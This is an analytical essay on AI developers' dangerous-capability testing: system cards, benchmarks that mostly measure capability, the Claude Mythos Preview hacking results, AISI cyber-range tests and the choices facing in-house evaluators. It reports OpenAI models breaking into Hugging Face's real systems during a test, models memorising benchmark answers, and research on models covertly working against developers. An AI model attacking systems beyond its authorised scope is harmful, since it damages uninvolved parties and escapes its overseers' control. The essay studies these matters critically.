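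In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over schedules, drafts and messages, which journalists can't do. These records could show when evaluators received a model, what they told executives and what they left out of the system card. Former OpenAI staff have already testified under oath in Musk's case against the company.

The threat of a lawsuit gives executives a reason to allow more time for tests, but company lawyers may advise evaluators to put fewer doubts in writing, since a jury could later read a candid sentence about time pressure. Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, although Anthropic admitted to time pressure in the Opus 4.6 card several months after the Raines sued OpenAI.

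### Experiments and polls

The best way to test whether safety assurances persuade people is to show the assurances to some people and not others. No published experiment seems to have done this with a system card, but research on simpler assurances offers some clues.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about a label certifying that an AI system was trustworthy. The label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. It eased worries about privacy and data protection more than doubts about how well the system worked.

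That supports the idea that a simple mark of approval can reassure people who haven't examined what it is based on. But the participants were judging imaginary situations and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. An independent certificate is also different from a developer's report on its own product, and a label is much easier to take in than 200 pages of results and caveats. A system card could therefore reassure people less, or they could notice only that one exists and treat it as a label.

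Polls suggest that companies have plenty of distrust to overcome. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% of Americans said they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The question was about businesses in general, not AI developers. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published the same year and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

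Neither poll can show what caused any change in trust. Companies published far more about their safety tests between 2023 and 2025, but people also got used to chatbots at work, and most people have probably never heard of a system card. Both polls were conducted before the model break-ins of 2026, so trust may have fallen since.

An experiment on system cards wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give one group a short news story about a new model, a second group the same story with a sentence saying that the company's safety team had tested it, and a third group a version that also said how long the test lasted. If about half of people would support the release without any assurance, the study would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change. Critics would predict that the second group would be more supportive than the first,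 and that telling the third group the test lasted one week would make little difference. If the third group were more doubtful instead, disclosing the length of testing would be a simple remedy.

Finding the right participants is the harder problem. Researchers can learn little from a survey of ordinary adults about the few dozen officials, senators and large customers whose decisions could delay a model or speed up its adoption. These people have expert staff and may read the caveats. They also have more reason than most to accept a convenient assurance, because rejecting it could mean fighting a powerful company or losing a useful product.

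## Whether testing for danger feeds capability claims and hype

Critics also suspect that testing for danger helps AI companies advertise their models, even if the evaluators only mean to warn people. This suspicion covers three effects that each need their own evidence. A company may use a model's score on a danger test as a selling point. Elicitation may improve the product if evaluators' tasks and scaffolds end up in training or in the software that customers use. And a company's warnings may exaggerate what its model can do.

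### SWE-bench Verified, from risk test to launch table

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is probably the clearest example of a danger test that became a selling point. Outside researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, having built it from real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

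OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench tasks to measure risk. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do software engineering without human help was a key part of the Medium risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. The company worried that SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were, because some of the tasks were impossible. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one, and eliminated 68.3% of them. GPT-4o, using the best open-source scaffold, solved 33.2% of the tasks OpenAI kept for the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original.

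OpenAI thanked its Preparedness team for supporting the work but did not say which of the 16 authors were on the team. The team helped with the benchmark but may not have led it.

A doubled score is good publicity, and OpenAI seems to have anticipated the suspicion, because it wrote that its goal was not to inflate scores. As evidence, it noted that scores rose within each level of difficulty, as they should when impossible tasks are removed. If the developers had merely removed hard tasks, those scores would have stayed the same. The correction looks sound, and it also made every model look better.

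By February 2026, SWE-bench Verified had become a standard metric in the launches of leading models, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) acknowledged. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports SWE-bench Verified results among the model's capabilities (page 19) and results for a harder subset of the benchmark among the tests for dangerous autonomy (page 187).

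This double use supports the critics' case less than it first appears to. SWE-bench was already one of the most popular coding tests before OpenAI revised it, and companies would have advertised their coding scores anyway. OpenAI's risk work gave them a more accurate measure to quote and the credibility of 93 professional reviewers.

The benchmark later became unreliable for both purposes. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, which meant the models had seen them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's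 tasks are broken too. The company still uses coding results to show progress at launches and to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so a faulty benchmark can mislead both its customers and its safety staff.

#### Forecasts based on danger tests

Companies can also use danger tests to support predictions. In submissions to the White House, Anthropic said it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027." Jack Clark, who then oversaw the Frontier Red Team, told Goldman in 2025 that this forecast came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running. He cited complex, multi-step hacking tasks, on which scores kept rising "despite the vibes of people saying maybe AI is slowing down."

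This is unusually direct evidence that a company uses results from a danger test to support its claims about progress. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, and its investors were paying partly for a forecast of powerful AI. But Clark wasn't necessarily exaggerating, and a company whose private test scores are climbing would mislead the government by keeping quiet about them.

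Clark said nobody could game these tests because Anthropic had never published them. Keeping tests private prevents the problem that ruined SWE-bench Verified, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests support the forecast. "Really powerful" is also vague enough that Anthropic could claim success in many circumstances.

### Why a danger score is also a capability score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety tests track general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

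The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. A model with standardized scores b₁ to b₁₂ gets a capability score of w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂, where w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.

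The researchers then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
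|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
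| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, about half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on truthfulness.

Ren and colleagues gave an example from BBQ, a bias benchmark. Its creators had included one set of questions only as an ordinary reading test for comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers reported results on those questions as a measure of safety.

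The bottom row of the table is the closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Ren and colleagues concluded that tests of weapons knowledge are not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models get worse safety scores. This eases concern about false claims of safety but raises concern about hype. If more capable models nearly always score worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, a record level of danger is also a sign of high capability. A company that reports such a record in its chapter on risks is therefore also publishing a capability result.

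The correlation is limited evidence. The models ranged from very small to some of the largest open models of the time, and differences in size can make scores on almost any two tests correlate. A danger test might rank three or four leading models of similar ability quite differently from a general test. The study also measured models' scores, not companies' advertising, so it is better evidence that safetywashing is possible than of how often it happens.

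#### Later studies

The two main follow-ups in 2026 extended this work but were not strict replications. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They again found a problem with BBQ, whose accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. They also found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same thing often ranked the models differently.

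*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests of how safely AI agents behave, using up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model decides whether recorded actions were unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when the researchers counted correct decisions about both safe and unsafe actions, but only 0.16 when they counted correct decisions about safe actions alone. The second correlation had been 0.85 with nine models.

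These results narrow the 2024 finding. Whether a safety test mostly measures ability can depend on how researchers score it and which models they include. Wang and colleagues also found that a model could score respectably on R-Judge's main metric by calling everything unsafe, beating five models that did distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. A company quoting that metric could give customers a false impression of its model without having made it more capable.

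### Whether elicitation improves the product

Evaluators who test for danger write difficult tasks and software that checks the answers automatically, which are also useful for training. A developer could have a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked. OpenAI published its notes on the SWE-bench tasks and helped build a more reliable system for running them, so its competitors could use both.

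The best public evidence that test material has entered training is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions never specified. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes.

Remembering the setting helped GPT-5.2 pass the test but probably did little for customers with new problems. The tasks came from public code that developers collect for training anyway, and OpenAI did not report that anyone had trained on the benchmark deliberately. The product looked better than it was, which is a reason to distrust the score tables published at launch but not evidence that evaluators improved the model.

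Scaffolds could have a larger effect. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of SWE-bench tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Such gains can matter a lot to customers, but OpenAI credited them to progress in the wider developer community, not to its own danger tests.

METR's comparison of scaffolds also counts against the idea that evaluators give companies valuable new methods. If METR's general-purpose scaffolds did no better than Claude Code and Codex, the companies' product teams had probably already found most of the same improvements. METR's specialized scaffold for speeding up AI calculations is more likely to have been valuable to them, since faster calculations make models cheaper to train and run, but there seems to be no public evidence that any company adopted the method.

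In-house evaluators could help improve products in less visible ways, for example by telling the training team which long tasks a model fails and why. A company's records of which tasks it used in training, and who wrote them, could show how much this matters. Without such records, the claim that elicitation substantially improves products is plausible but poorly supported. It would be surprising if scaffolds from a group as small as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mattered more than the work of a whole company trying to build better products.

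Danger tests can also make a product less useful. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in 2026, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, whose release was more restricted, but Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. It also gives worse answers about how to build cutting-edge AI. These limits also affect people with harmless questions, such as biology students. Not every restriction is purely about safety. Fable 5 also won't help with distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, and this restriction helps protect Anthropic from competitors.

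### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human guidance. Anthropic worried that attackers would use the same ability if anyone could buy access.

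Instead, the company offered the model, for cybersecurity use only, to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Anthropic stated in a footnote that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. Defenders can say that the company went beyond its own rules and gave up sales, while critics can say that it had no obligation to withhold the model and chose the most dramatic way to announce it.

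The system card was more measured than the decision might suggest. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, although it acknowledged substantial uncertainty. A company trying only to frighten people would have had little reason to say the risks were low.

But the card also showcased the model's abilities. Anthropic reported its results in mathematics, coding and research, then spent about 20 pages on "Impressions", including outputs that staff had found striking or amusing. The chapter on hacking was only seven pages long, although Anthropic published a separate technical post on that subject. Anthropic said it wanted to document the model while developing the next ones for general use. Future customers could read the card as a preview of what they would soon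 be able to buy.

#### An earlier model that its developer held back

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in 2019 over GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text. That February, the company announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

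OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 shows why people were skeptical of Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's was easier to verify. OpenAI was predicting how people would use convincing text, which it could not easily test in advance. Anthropic was describing flaws in particular programs, whose maintainers could check whether the flaws were real.

#### The charge of fear-based marketing

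OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic's approach to building a bomb, then offering to sell a $100 million shelter to customers of its choosing. Altman thought fear was an effective way to justify keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few people who considered themselves trustworthy.

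Altman had an obvious interest in making a competitor's achievement sound like a sales pitch. In the remarks Neowin quoted, he talked about Anthropic's motives and did not dispute any particular flaw that the company said its model had found. His criticism had some commercial basis, though. The DeepLearning.AI article reported that Fable 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview and twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, so the preview cost about four times as much as the flagship. A high price and a select list of customers are common ways to make a product seem special, but a more powerful model can also cost more to run.

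Five months later, OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Either it had also taken up fear-based marketing, or restricting such models is a reasonable response to what they can do.

#### What the UK institute found

A more technical objection was that few people outside Anthropic could check its claims. AISI tested the model itself, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a clear step up from earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

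AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The software developer Simon Willison took the test as support for Anthropic's claims about finding security flaws (Willison, 2026). The test supports the broader claim that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. It is weaker evidence for the claim that the model found thousands of flaws in major software, because attacking a network that testers deliberately made vulnerable is a different task from finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser.

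Willison also cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more AISI spent on computation. Anthropic could afford to spend heavily on searching for flaws, so its budget may explain part of its success. That would make the result less impressive as a sign of the model's intelligence but no less worrying for defenders, because criminals and governments also have money to spend on such searches.

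Anthropic's lead was short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. This weakens any claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but it makes the original warning more credible, because a competitor's model showed much the same ability. In 2025, AISI estimated that models with downloadable weights trailed the leaders in hacking by 6 to 10 months. The gap later narrowed, but AISI warned that its measurements could not predict how soon these models would match Mythos Preview. Holding back a model may therefore give defenders only months to prepare.

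### Checking the warnings against later events

Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public for about two months, and by June 2026 it had released Fable 5 with the restrictions described above. A skeptic could ask how a model that was too dangerous in April had become safe enough to sell so soon. Anthropic could answer that it had never objected to releasing such a model with adequate safeguards. Amazon's warning that month about a way around those safeguards suggests that Anthropic had been too confident in them, not that it had exaggerated the danger.

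AISI's estimates of progress also proved too low. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and that a newer version of Mythos later completed the simulations the first had failed to complete.

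#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Until then, warnings about AI hackers had rested largely on tests in which people told a model what to attack and, in many cases, built the target.

The break-in is hard to explain as marketing, because OpenAI lost control of its own evaluation, harmed another company and gave its critics a vivid example. The incident is limited as evidence about Mythos Preview, because a different developer made the models involved. One break-in is also too little to estimate how often such models would succeed against other companies.

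The incident does, however, show a risk of danger testing that is unrelated to hype. A test of hacking ability requires a model to hack, often with its safeguards off, and OpenAI's evaluation created the opportunity for the damage. Better containment would reduce that risk, and giving evaluators enough time to check the containment might also help.

#### The institute's hardest test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build the network, which belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike in AISI's earlier simulations, the designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems.

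Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time it completed a run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Both successful models designed experiments and built their own tools as they went, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

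AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its staff had no model to sell and had watched the field closely for three years, yet they still underestimated the models. So by December, people who had taken the spring's warnings seriously had a better idea of what was coming than people who had dismissed them as marketing.

AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could make the models more effective. That is fair for the network they faced, but it was easier than AISI had planned. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features, which didn't work well in the simulation, and no human defenders were watching. The models might have failed more often on the intended network.

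Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up. Haigh added that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or get past a capable security team.

### How a true claim can still be promotional

Altman could have been right about Anthropic's marketing even if everything Anthropic claimed was true. Whether the announcement was promotional depended on why Anthropic made it, how the company worded it and who stood to gain, none of which affected whether Mythos Preview could find flaws in a browser.

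A company's commercial motive is a good reason to check its warning, but not to dismiss it without checking. People who dismissed the warning about Mythos Preview because Anthropic benefited from the publicity would have been badly prepared for the rest of 2026.

Accurate hype can also do more harm than false hype. Investors drawn in by an exaggerated claim may withdraw their money when the model disappoints them, whereas a true claim keeps the money coming and gives competitors a good reason to hurry. Critics who mainly fear a race between AI companies should therefore worry about honest reports of impressive abilities too. But keeping such reports secret would leave software makers and governments unprepared, and the companies would still know how capable their models were.

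News coverage can make a true test result misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported that the model took just over five hours, without explaining that this was its best time. Engadget put the same figure in its headline but gave the median in the article. The result came from a government institute, so both outlets made the model sound about three times as fast without an AI company's help.

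#### What would show that a company had exaggerated

Outsiders could test Anthropic's claim about thousands of serious flaws by checking a random sample. Suppose the makers of the affected software examined 100 of the reported flaws and confirmed that 90 were new and serious. The true share among all the reported flaws would probably be between about 82% and 95%, and the claim would be broadly right. If they confirmed only 20, Anthropic would need to explain why most of the sample wasn't confirmed. Some of this checking has to wait, because publishing a flaw before the software's maker has fixed it would help attackers.

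A fair comparison with older models would be just as useful. If Opus 4.6 could find most of the same flaws with the same budget and hints about where to look, Anthropic would have been advertising its staff's effort as a leap in its model's ability. For attacks on networks, AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same budget, and its comparison of the steps each completed suggests that the leap was real.

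Internal records could reveal exaggeration that no outside test would catch. A company might tell the public that a model is too dangerous to release while telling its executives that the real obstacle is a lack of computing power. It might also drop its restrictions as soon as a competitor catches up, without improving its safeguards or learning anything new about the danger. Fable 5 doesn't fit that pattern very well, because Anthropic kept its restrictions on security questions after GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities.

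Selective reporting is easier for readers to notice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%) but had improved much more elsewhere. A company that reported only spectacular improvements from its evaluators, model after model, would probably be leaving out results like that one.

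## Whether an evaluator should take the job, and on what terms

Anyone offered a job on an in-house evaluation team must weigh the dangers they might find against the credibility they would lend to the company's releases. Few evaluators have published their reasoning about this choice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has mostly written about how companies should test. The fullest accounts come from a careers nonprofit and from people who did other work at AI companies, but much of their reasoning applies to evaluators.

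### Arguments for and against joining

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), advises readers to avoid most jobs at these companies because the work mainly speeds up the development of dangerous systems. It makes an exception for jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risks, which it thinks can be useful even if the company as a whole makes things worse. It says a leading company could do good by, among other things, designing tests for danger and credibly warning others about the results. It also tells employees to consider whether their work will lead to harmful hype. 80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

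In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining the company in November 2025. He was going to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, not test models, but he acknowledged that safety-minded people who join AI companies may encourage "wrongful amounts of trust in the company." To counter this, he published his disagreements. He wrote that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world, but he cared more about whether his own work there would be.

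This remedy works only for people who read the disclaimer. A hospital choosing an AI model will see at most the system card, and won't know what the model's evaluators think of their employer. Evaluators who want to avoid giving a false impression have to get their doubts into the card.

Carlsmith was also wary of plans to do good that depend on Anthropic acting at great cost to its business. This concern is serious for evaluators, because their warnings matter most when acting on them is expensive. The delays to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra show that companies sometimes accept such costs, though neither delay lasted long.

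One reader commented that Carlsmith's post amounted to a full case for refusing the job, and that he could do more good by working toward an international treaty. Other critics object more broadly to talented people joining AI companies. The forum post *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* urged people who want to do good to be less optimistic about working at large AI companies, "even in safety roles." A comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that encouraging ethical people to join the companies had weakened academia's role as an independent critic and government adviser.

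A candidate should compare the job with the other work they could do, as well as with doing nothing. Someone who tested the same models for a government institute would have less access and probably less pay, but would not work for the developer.

### Whether a replacement would do the same

80,000 Hours argues that refusing a job at an AI company would probably make a difference, even though many people apply. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next applicant, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. 80,000 Hours adds that if the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case against doing it even if someone else would.

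For evaluators, being better at the job has two effects. They find more dangers, but they may also make the company's assurances more believable.

We can compare these effects using the earlier illustration, in which one model in ten is dangerous and finding the danger takes an average of 60 days. Suppose the person the company would otherwise hire works at that speed, and the candidate works twice as fast. In a week, the candidate would catch 21% of dangerous models and the replacement 11%. Over 1,000 releases, 100 of them dangerous, the candidate would catch about ten more. So for any one release, hiring the candidate has about a 1% chance of exposing a danger that the replacement would miss. Hiring the candidate matters less if executives ignore some findings, and more if the job would otherwise stay empty and the company would release its models untested.

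Suppose outsiders sometimes insist on another month of testing when the replacement is in charge. If they insisted every time, the extra month would expose about 35 additional dangerous models per 1,000 releases. Suppose also that they would trust the candidate so much that they would never insist. The candidate would then do more harm than good by taking the job if outsiders would have insisted on the extra month for at least 28% of the replacement's releases.

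An individual evaluator's reputation probably doesn't lend a release that much credibility, though nobody seems to have measured this. Still, talented evaluators can't assume they should take the job just because they are better at finding dangers. They can avoid much of the harm of lending credibility to a rushed release by making the limits of their tests clear. Evaluators may also help improve the product, but that effect is probably smaller than the other two.

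Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, attacked a larger-scale version of the replacement argument. In posts quoted in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he said people at Anthropic believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

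Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His work made models more capable, so he had a stronger reason to leave than an evaluator would. But his point about collective responsibility applies to evaluators too, because a company can't easily replace a whole team that refuses to sign off on a release. Evaluators can also stay in their jobs and agree among themselves on the minimum conditions for a test.

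### If nobody can solve alignment

In the forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, one critic argues that no leading AI company has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than humans. The critic doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, even if they resisted the company's incentives. A researcher who did have an important insight might not be allowed to take it elsewhere.

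This argument is about finding a solution, which isn't an evaluator's job. If evaluators discover that a model can help a novice make a virus, the company can withhold the model or restrict its answers without knowing how to align a superintelligence. If alignment proved impossible, evidence of danger would be even more valuable, because it could persuade governments to stop companies from building more powerful models. Carlsmith argues that AI companies are well placed to share credible evidence of danger, which can support efforts to slow or halt development.

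The finding still has to reach someone who is willing and able to act on it. Evaluators can also lend a release unearned credibility whether or not alignment is solvable. A regulator who takes a week-long test as proof of safety is wrong either way, although the mistake could do more damage if nobody can fix the problem later. Pessimism about alignment therefore makes both true warnings and false reassurance more important, so it doesn't settle whether a candidate should take the job.

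### One week of testing and a request to sign

In an invented case, an evaluator has seven days with the final version of a model and finds nothing alarming. A trial with human participants is unfinished. The evaluator's manager asks them to approve a system card summary describing the model as low risk. With the illustration's figures, the week of testing has reduced the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 9%.

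| Choice | If a colleague can sign instead | If nobody else can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign as written | Same release, with the evaluator vouching for it | Release goes ahead on a claim the test doesn't support |
| Sign with the limits in the summary | Release probably goes ahead, with better-informed readers if the limits stay in | Release probably goes ahead, with better-informed readers |
| Refuse | Release probably goes ahead, with an objection on record | Release waits |
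| Resign | Release probably goes ahead, and the public may learn why the evaluator left | Release waits until the company finds a replacement |

The evaluator could honestly sign the summary as written if there were other evidence that the risk was low, such as the model being a minor update to one the team had tested for months. Without such evidence, it isn't a good reason to sign that a colleague would do it if the evaluator refused. The evaluator would be approving a claim they didn't believe, and would find it harder to object to the same wording next time.

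A more honest summary would say that testers had seven days and did not find the ability, that a search this long would miss it about eight times in nine if it were there, and that the human trial was unfinished. Evaluators who don't know how often their tests miss an ability should say so. These facts need to appear beside the conclusion, not 170 pages later as in the Opus 4.6 system card.

An evaluator who signs with the limits stated can still look for the next danger and avoids giving the release much of the unearned credibility. The company could still release the model the same day. Executives could also cut the caveats after the evaluator had approved the draft, so the evaluator would be wise to approve only the final text.

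If the company won't include the limits, the evaluator should refuse. A written refusal can matter even if someone else quickly signs instead, as long as it reaches the people who decide. Before the Challenger launch, the officials who made the final decision didn't know that engineers had objected. A refusal is also more likely to work if it comes with a specific request, such as ten more days to finish the human trial. Executives can agree to that more easily than to a general demand for caution.

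Resigning at this point would give up a lot for an uncertain benefit. The evaluator hasn't found a danger to warn anyone about and would lose the chance to find one in the next model. But a resignation can get the public's attention. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. Calls for a slowdown by AI companies' chief executives added to the surge, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed people, so Coxon may have succeeded partly because of his timing.

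Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a much vaguer letter. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't identify any decision that had gone wrong, so readers couldn't tell whether he was complaining about rushed tests or something else.

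Resigning makes more sense if the company repeatedly hides the limits of its tests and the evaluator can say so publicly. But confidentiality agreements may force evaluators who resign to be vague. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity in the company to stay free to criticize it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit, which also makes it easier to refuse to sign such a promise.

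### Terms that could change the balance

The hypothetical evaluator has few good choices, partly because executives control the schedule, the wording and the evaluator's job. Better terms of employment could change that. AI companies have recently offered outsiders some of these terms, which their own staff lack.

#### Time and the power to delay

An evaluator could ask for a guaranteed number of days, counted from when the team receives the final version of a model. The number should depend on how much is new. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar scale for outsiders, with basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for large leaps in capability. They note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

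A guaranteed testing window could put a careful company at a disadvantage unless its rivals had one too, as they would under the minimum testing period Adler proposed.

The power to delay a release would help when the guaranteed time turns out to be too short. Evaluators could have a power short of a veto, such as the right to postpone each release once by ten working days unless the chief executive overruled them in writing and informed the board. But a release they chose not to delay would then gain more credibility, and executives might pressure them not to delay it.

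#### METR's right to publish at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, but Anthropic's staff can otherwise share information with them much as they would with a colleague.

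Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR soon had criticism of the August risk report to publish.

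Not every outside evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, in the lowest, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. Anthropic overstates METR's independence when it compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, because a bank doesn't choose its own examiners.

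In-house evaluators don't appear to have a comparable right. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get the company's approval for public writing about his work there. He could otherwise write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. Those terms suited him because he wanted to keep publishing essays, but an evaluator under the same terms would need approval to write publicly that a biology test they had run was too short.

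#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups were more limited. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

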